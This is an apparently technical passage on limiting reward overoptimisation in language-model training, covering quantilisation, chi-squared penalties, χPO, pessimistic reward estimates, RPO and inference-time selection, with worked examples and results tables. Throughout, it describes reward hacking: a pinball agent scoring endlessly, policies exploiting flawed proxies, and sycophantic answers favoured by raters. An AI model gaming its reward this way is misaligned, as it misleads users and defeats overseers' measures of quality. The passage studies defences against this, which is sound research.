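Early stopping is the simplest limit, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no better results than stopping early. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality guarantees that

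change in average true reward ≤ √(K/2)

after a move of K nats. At 0.02 nats the change is at most 0.1, even in the heavy-tailed example. Above 2 nats the inequality guarantees nothing, and all three of the runs by Stiennon and colleagues mentioned earlier went further than that.

A developer who wants to move the model further has to find the peak in quality by experiment. In tests reported in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), summaries from a DPO model were best about halfway through the first pass over the data and then got worse. Finding such a peak requires reliable judgements of quality during training.

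Early stopping prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones. For example, training may stop after the policy has learned to pad its answers but before it has learned to check its arithmetic.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a limit on individual outputs instead of an average. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), motivates it with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs, ranked by proxy reward:

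new probability = reference probability / q for outputs in the top fraction q, and 0 for the rest

With q = 0.1, a developer could approximate this by drawing 1,000 outputs and picking one at random from the 100 that score highest.

No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If each output has some hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under the quantiliser ≤ average cost under the reference policy / q

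whatever the cost is and however badly the proxy misjudges it. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 gives it at most once in 1,000. In the heavy-tailed example, the chance of an error above one million could rise from 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻¹¹, not to 0.001.

In Gans's example, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses response C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time. Mean true quality is then 0.88, slightly above the KL-penalised policy's highest value. It falls to 0.80 with q = 0.1, and with q = 0.02 the quantiliser always chooses C, so the developer still has to choose q well.

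Best-of-n satisfies the same bound on expected harm, with n in place of 1/q, because an output can win only if one of the n draws produces it. This is one reason best-of-n with a modest n is relatively safe.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee and examines when it fails. If true reward is never higher than the proxy reward, and the reference policy's average shortfall is at most k, then

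average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. The guarantee disappears if the proxy can also underrate outputs by any amount. The reference policy might then look fine on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and the quantiliser could keep the harms and discard the benefits. In that case, only copying the reference policy is guaranteed to be safe.

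Carey tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks and games with flawed rewards. In one, a pinball game, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points forever. The quantilisers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks, but on two they did somewhat worse than agents that imitated all the demonstrations. The clear success was with a hopping robot, at q = 0.01, though quantilisation's theoretical guarantees don't cover that task. The tests therefore support quantilisation over unlimited optimisation, but give only weak reasons to prefer it to no optimisation.

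The bound also limits benefits. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 solves it at most 10% of the time, even with a perfect proxy. A developer also has to apply the limit to the whole task. If an agent quantilises each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, some sequences could become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy.

### The chi-squared divergence

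The chi-squared divergence also penalises large changes to individual outputs, but without a hard cap. Instead of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, it averages the ratio itself, minus 1:

χ² = average under the new policy of (new probability / reference probability − 1)

The difference is huge for policies that produce a few very unusual outputs:

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio | Chi-squared divergence |
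|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed exploit, used 0.1% of the time | 0.02 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 16 | 7.3 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 9 |

The exploit is by far the closest of the three to the reference policy when measured by KL divergence, but by far the furthest by the other two measures.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee from this divergence. The guarantee covers proxies whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under the reference policy, which excludes rewards that were poor proxies from the start. The paper's definition of reward hacking, mentioned earlier, has the same requirement.

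To see where the guarantee comes from, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r × true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at divergence χ² can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Whatever proxy gain is left over must come from true reward, so

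true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations. In Gans's example r is 0.88. At k = 30 the bound guarantees that mean true quality rises by at least 0.088, and it actually rises by 0.119. At k = 200 the bound allows a fall of up to 0.20, and quality actually falls by 0.19. Unlike the KL divergence, then, this calculation gives a usable warning, provided the developer knows r. Estimating r requires some trustworthy ratings of the reference policy's outputs.

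Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective: the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². A more reliable proxy needs a smaller penalty. For agents, they measure how much two policies differ in the situations they reach as well as in their actions. One of their simulated policies gave diabetes patients only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, comparing actions alone is equivalent.

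They tested the objective in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength, and higher is better:

| Setting | Reference policy | No limit | KL, actions only | Chi-squared, situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
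| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every limit was far better than none. The chi-squared limit achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did for insulin dosing, but only 11% for pandemic policy, so the amount of improvement given up varies a lot between tasks. In the agent tasks, most of the advantage over the usual KL penalty came from measuring situations as well as actions. For the chatbot, the chi-squared limit beat the KL limit by less than the variation between runs. Choosing the best penalty strength also required access to the true reward, which developers don't normally have.

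### A chi-squared version of DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO with a method called χPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, χPO uses

ratio + log(ratio)

For large ratios, the first term dominates. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the ideal KL-penalised policy can make an output up to exp(20), or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference model does. Under χPO, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β, or 21 times.

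The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy one might have wanted. Let C be that other policy's chi-squared divergence plus 1, which measures how poorly the data cover it, and let n be the number of comparisons. With a suitable β, the trained policy falls short by at most an amount proportional to

√(C/n)

A policy that picks from the top 10% of the reference policy's outputs has C = 10, and one that picks from the top 1% has C = 100. Matching the second policy as accurately as the first therefore takes ten times as many comparisons. DPO has no such guarantee, because its error can depend on the policy that the data cover worst. But the guarantee's constant in front of the square root grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and choosing the best β requires knowing C.

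Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. χPO degrades much less when the developer trains for too long or sets the penalty too low, though it too got worse after four passes at the higher β. Part of this robustness may come from χPO staying closer to the reference policy at the same β. The table therefore doesn't show that χPO beats a DPO run with a well-chosen β and stopping point.

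χPO forgoes the same kind of improvement as quantilisation. If the reference policy writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, a 21-fold increase still leaves it very rare, however sure the raters are that it is excellent.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer sampled both answers in each pair from the reference policy and that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved that without the second assumption, data that cover the best policy well are not enough for any method to guarantee good results. Pooled ratings from people who want different things often violate that assumption.

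## Optimising a cautious estimate of the reward

Limits on how far the policy can move discourage unusual answers even when raters have tested them thoroughly. Pessimism instead makes the policy more cautious where the ratings provide less evidence. The developer finds the reward functions consistent with the ratings, scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score.

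### A well-tested answer and a promising one

Suppose raters have compared two answers, A and B, with the same standard answer, which counts as zero.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 130 of 200 | 3 of 4 |
| Fitted score | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Standard error | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Lowest plausible score | 0.32 | −1.21 |

The fitted score is the Bradley–Terry estimate, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. Its standard error is about √(1/wins + 1/losses), though this is rough when there are only four comparisons. The last row gives the fitted score minus two standard errors.

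Ordinary optimisation picks B and pessimism picks A, even though B is probably the better answer. If the developer has only these ratings to go on, the chance that B is better is about two in three.

The case for A depends on how many answers the optimisation searches. If there are 1,000 more answers, all exactly as good as the standard one, and raters compare each with it four times, about 312 will win at least three times. About 62 will win all four, which gives them an infinite fitted score. By contrast, an answer no better than the standard one has less than a one in 10,000 chance of winning 130 comparisons out of 200. If the optimisation searches enough answers with few ratings, the top-scoring answer will nearly always be one that got its score by luck.

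### The lower confidence bound

Raters never see most of the answers a language model could write, so a developer needs a way to carry uncertainty over from rated answers to unrated ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do this by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of known features. They then score a policy by

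lowest plausible reward = (x − v)·θ − f × √((x − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − v))

- x is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, and v is that of a baseline. The formula needs a baseline because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.
- θ is the set of weights that best fits the ratings.
- Σ records how the two answers in each comparison differed, averaged over all comparisons. The square root is large if the policy's answers differ from the baseline in ways that few comparisons tested.
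- λI is a small addition that keeps the calculation stable where there are no data.
- f sets the width of the confidence interval. For a fixed number of features it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

The guarantee holds because, with high probability, the true reward is among the plausible ones, so the chosen policy's true reward is at least as high as its lowest plausible reward. That value is at least as high as the best policy's lowest plausible reward, because the method chooses the policy for which this value is highest. The best policy's lowest plausible reward is below its true reward by at most 2f times its own square-root term. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by no more than that amount.

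Zhu and colleagues also proved that ordinary maximum likelihood, which optimises against the best-fitting weights, can fail where the pessimistic version succeeds. Their example has four possible answers and two features. The first feature could be an unsupported claim, which lowers true reward by 1, and the second a worked example, which raises it by 0.1.

| Answer | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
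| Claim and example | −0.9 | n − 1, all against claim only |
| Claim only | −1 | n − 1 as above, and one against neither |
| Neither | 0 | One, against claim only |
| Example only | 0.1 | None |

Only one comparison gives information about the value of the unsupported claim, and the rater has a 27% chance of choosing the answer that contains it. If the rater does, the fitted weight on the claim is positive, and maximum likelihood picks an answer at least 1 point worse than the best. Comparing the first two answers a million more times doesn't help, because both contain the claim, so the expected loss is at least 0.1 however large n is.

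The pessimistic version accounts for which weight is unreliable. With 10,000 comparisons and "neither" as the baseline, the square root is about 100 for the answer with both features and about 1 for the answer with just the example. The penalty then cancels the expected benefit of the claim. The shortfall of the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### What the ratings have to cover

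The guarantee depends on how well the ratings cover good answers, not bad ones. Optimising a maximum-likelihood estimate requires data on every answer that the estimate might overrate, whereas optimising a pessimistic estimate avoids poorly tested answers even without data showing that they are bad.

Ratings can cover an answer that nobody rated. In the example, nobody rated the best answer, but it differed from the baseline only by including a worked example, and thousands of comparisons showed what a worked example adds. If the best policy does something that no comparison tested, the guarantee gives only a weak bound on how far the chosen policy can fall short of it. The chosen policy will still do nearly as well as any policy that the ratings cover well.

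The theoretical guarantees are much weaker for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly applicable to them. When the reward is not linear in the model's weights, their bound on the error no longer shrinks to zero as ratings accumulate. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy can act as a rough form of pessimism. Other researchers have looked for closer approximations to pessimism.

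### Imitating the answers that raters preferred

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use an adversary instead of a set of plausible rewards. For each policy, the adversary chooses the reward function that minimises the sum of how badly the reward fits the ratings and η times the policy's average advantage over a baseline. The developer then picks the policy for which this minimum is highest.

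In the earlier example, cutting B's score from 1.10 to 0 adds only 0.5 to the total loss on the ratings, because B has only four ratings. Cutting A's score from 0.62 to 0 adds 9.1. The adversary can therefore remove B's advantage with only a small increase in loss, but not A's.

Searching over reward functions for every policy would be impractical with a language model. Liu, Lu and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the reward functions, the order can be reversed, so that the policy responds to each reward function. The best response is the ideal KL-penalised policy, and the reward can be written in terms of that policy, as in DPO. Most of the adversary's term then cancels, which leaves

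loss = DPO loss − ηβ × average log probability of the baseline answers

If the baseline answers are the ones raters preferred, the second term is ordinary supervised training on those answers. The method, called regularised preference optimisation (RPO), is then DPO with this supervised term added.

RPO's imitation term counters DPO's tendency to move probability to responses that no rater has seen. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and raters compared only the first two, preferring the first. A policy that splits its answers equally between the first and third responses minimises the DPO loss, but its average reward is only 0.5. Only a policy that always gives the first response minimises the RPO loss.

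Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. GPT-4 judged the head-to-head comparisons and the two public benchmarks.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

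RPO did better in every comparison, but not by much. The head-to-head win rates come from only 150 prompts per model, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The clearest difference was that DPO made the raters' preferred answers steadily less likely during training, while RPO largely prevented this. But RPO trains the model to make those answers likely, so this result doesn't show that RPO prevents a decline in quality. It would have been more informative to measure quality as training continued well past the point where quality peaked.

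Imitating the preferred answers too strongly also makes it hard for a policy to improve on them, and the preferred answer in a pair may only be the better of two poor ones.

### Pessimism without training

Best-of-n uses a single number for two jobs. A larger n makes it more likely that a good answer is among the draws, but it also gives the reward model more chances to pick one that it overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the two effects. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's outputs. Let C measure coverage as it did for χPO: the chi-squared divergence, plus 1, of the policy that the developer would like to match. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

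C/n + ε√n

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer. The second grows with n because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, so the average squared error can grow at most n-fold. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the sum is lowest at about 0.19, when n is near 160. At n = 10,000 the sum is 1, which is the full range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

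Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It draws n answers and gives each a weight of

(score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative

where λ is the number that makes the weights average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This approximates the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce. A larger β means more caution, and n can be as large as the developer can afford.

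Suppose 50 of 100 answers score 0.2, 49 score 0.6 and one scores 1.0. Best-of-100 always returns the answer that scores 1.0. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.408 and the weights for the three scores are 0, 1.92 and 5.92. The algorithm therefore returns the top-scoring answer about 6% of the time and one of the 49 otherwise. If the top-scoring answer is really worthless and the other scores are right, the returned answer has an average quality of 0.56, compared with 0 for best-of-100. Drawing more answers in the same proportions wouldn't change these averages.

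For any fixed β, the algorithm has a guaranteed minimum quality that doesn't fall as n grows, although its actual quality can still fall towards that minimum. With the best β, the algorithm's shortfall is at most about ε√C, or 0.03 with the numbers above. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee much better. Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth cuts this bound to an eighth, but it cuts the bound for best-of-n only to a quarter, even with the ideal n. To set the best β, developers need to know C and ε, but they usually don't.

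The team tested the algorithm on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, using four reward models. These are the changes in accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K, relative to a single answer, with margins of error of about one point:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
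| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented a clear loss but achieved almost no improvement. With the two strongest, it made no clear difference. Pessimism also mostly did better on harder maths problems and on exam questions, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

The comparison also favours the algorithm, because the team used the best β for it but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. In some cases, a better choice of n would have improved on the results in the middle column. On the other hand, the answers in these tests were either right or wrong, and the theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as any method on such tasks. The algorithm's benefit might be larger for open-ended writing.

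### Choosing how many answers to draw

If best-of-n does well at the right n, a developer could just look for that n. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune that does this without a separate test of every value. The developer collects one set of answers with both proxy scores and trusted judgements of quality, and converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The average quality of best-of-n is then

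average of quality(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹

over u, and HedgeTune finds the n at which this stops rising.

Suppose an answer's quality equals u, the fraction of answers with a lower estimated reward, up to u = 0.95, and is zero above that. Choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward from n draws then gives an average quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 with four draws and falls to 0.39 with 16, which is worse than not selecting at all.

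The same method can tune softer kinds of selection. One picks among n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(k × score), so a low k reduces the advantage of the highest-scoring answer. Another, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues show that when proxy scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalised policy with the same average score. A developer could therefore use best-of-Poisson to estimate how strongly to train a policy before starting the training.

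The researchers tested this with very small reward models as proxies and a larger one as the gold standard, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When gold reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen n or k kept it at or near its peak. It was best not to select at all if the proxy ranked answers badly from the start.

HedgeTune needs trusted judgements of answers that are rare in a random sample. The outcome of best-of-1,000, for example, depends mostly on the top 0.1% of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains about one of those. Quality can also peak more than once as n increases, so plotting the whole curve is safer than accepting the first solution. The n that is best on average may be far too high for some prompts, and Huang, Block and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for each prompt.

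### Caps and flattened scores

A cruder precaution is to limit the reward for very high scores. In reinforcement learning, a developer can replace the score with the predicted probability that the answer beats a typical reference answer. Leads of 1, 3 and 6 points over the reference then become rewards of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.998. Going from level with the reference to 1 point ahead adds 0.23, while going from 3 points ahead to 6 adds less than 0.05, so the policy gains more by improving mediocre answers than by pushing good ones to extremes.

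Making the reward level off at high scores has no effect on best-of-n with a single score, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. It can change which answer wins when the score is a sum. Suppose one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for warmth, and another scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 4 for warmth. The second wins by 4.5 to 3, but if warmth is capped at 1, the first wins by 3 to 1.5. The cap should be where extra warmth stops making answers better, and finding that point requires trusted judgements. It may also move as the other components change.

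Caps treat two answers with the same score alike, even if one is well tested and the other is untested, so they are not really pessimistic. They also don't prevent bad trade-offs below the cap. In the maths experiment by Yuan and colleagues, each reward component was capped at 1, but the model still traded accuracy for format and length.

### Misplaced confidence

Pessimism works only if the developer's estimate of uncertainty is roughly right. The formula from Zhu and colleagues assumes that a worked example adds the same value to every answer. Suppose raters saw the example only in answers with an unsupported claim, where it helps, but it confuses readers of an answer that was already clear. The answer with only the example might then have a true reward of −0.5. As comparisons accumulate, the estimated uncertainty shrinks, this answer's lowest plausible reward still climbs towards 0.1,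 and the method chooses it.

Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness when used to measure uncertainty, since it misses errors that the ensemble's members share. InferenceTimePessimism is less exposed because it doesn't estimate the uncertainty of each answer. It requires only an estimate of the reward model's average error on ordinary outputs, which a developer can get by having trusted judges assess a random sample. If that estimate is too low, though, the developer will set β too low.

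### The cost of caution

Pessimism favours familiar answers, even when an unusual one is better. If the answer that scored 1.0 in the example with 100 answers had been as good as its score, InferenceTimePessimism would have achieved an average quality of 0.62, while best-of-100 would have achieved 1. A policy trained on a cautious reward estimate may rarely produce unusual answers, so raters may rarely see the ones that are better.

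The remedy is to deploy cautiously while collecting ratings on answers whose quality is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the answers whose differences the existing data cover worst. If raters made 100 more comparisons for answer B and it kept winning three-quarters of them, its lowest plausible score would rise from −1.21 to 0.65, and the pessimistic choice would change from A to B. Pessimism is therefore much less limiting when a developer can collect new ratings than when the dataset is fixed. But there are far too many unusual answers to test them all, so someone still has to decide which ones look promising.

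### When the raters are confidently wrong

These guarantees cover errors in estimating what raters think. Liu, Lu and colleagues, for example, define the reward as the human's rating of a response. If raters approve of a fake grasp or a flattering answer, the lowest reward consistent with their ratings may still be high.

More ratings can make this worse. In the earlier sycophancy example, raters chose agreement over a correction 55% of the time, which gives agreement a fitted advantage of 0.20. After 100 comparisons, the lowest plausible advantage is −0.20, so a pessimistic developer who uses corrections as the baseline has no reason to favour agreement. After 10,000 comparisons, it rises to 0.16, and the developer now favours agreement because the ratings correctly show that raters prefer it.

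Some forms of pessimism still limit the damage, because they also restrict how much more likely any answer can become. A bias towards agreement then grows less than it would under unrestricted optimisation, but it doesn't go away. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) similarly conclude that staying close to the outputs that pass a learned safety filter limits how far selection amplifies the filter's mistakes, but can't remove the unsafe answers the filter has already let through.
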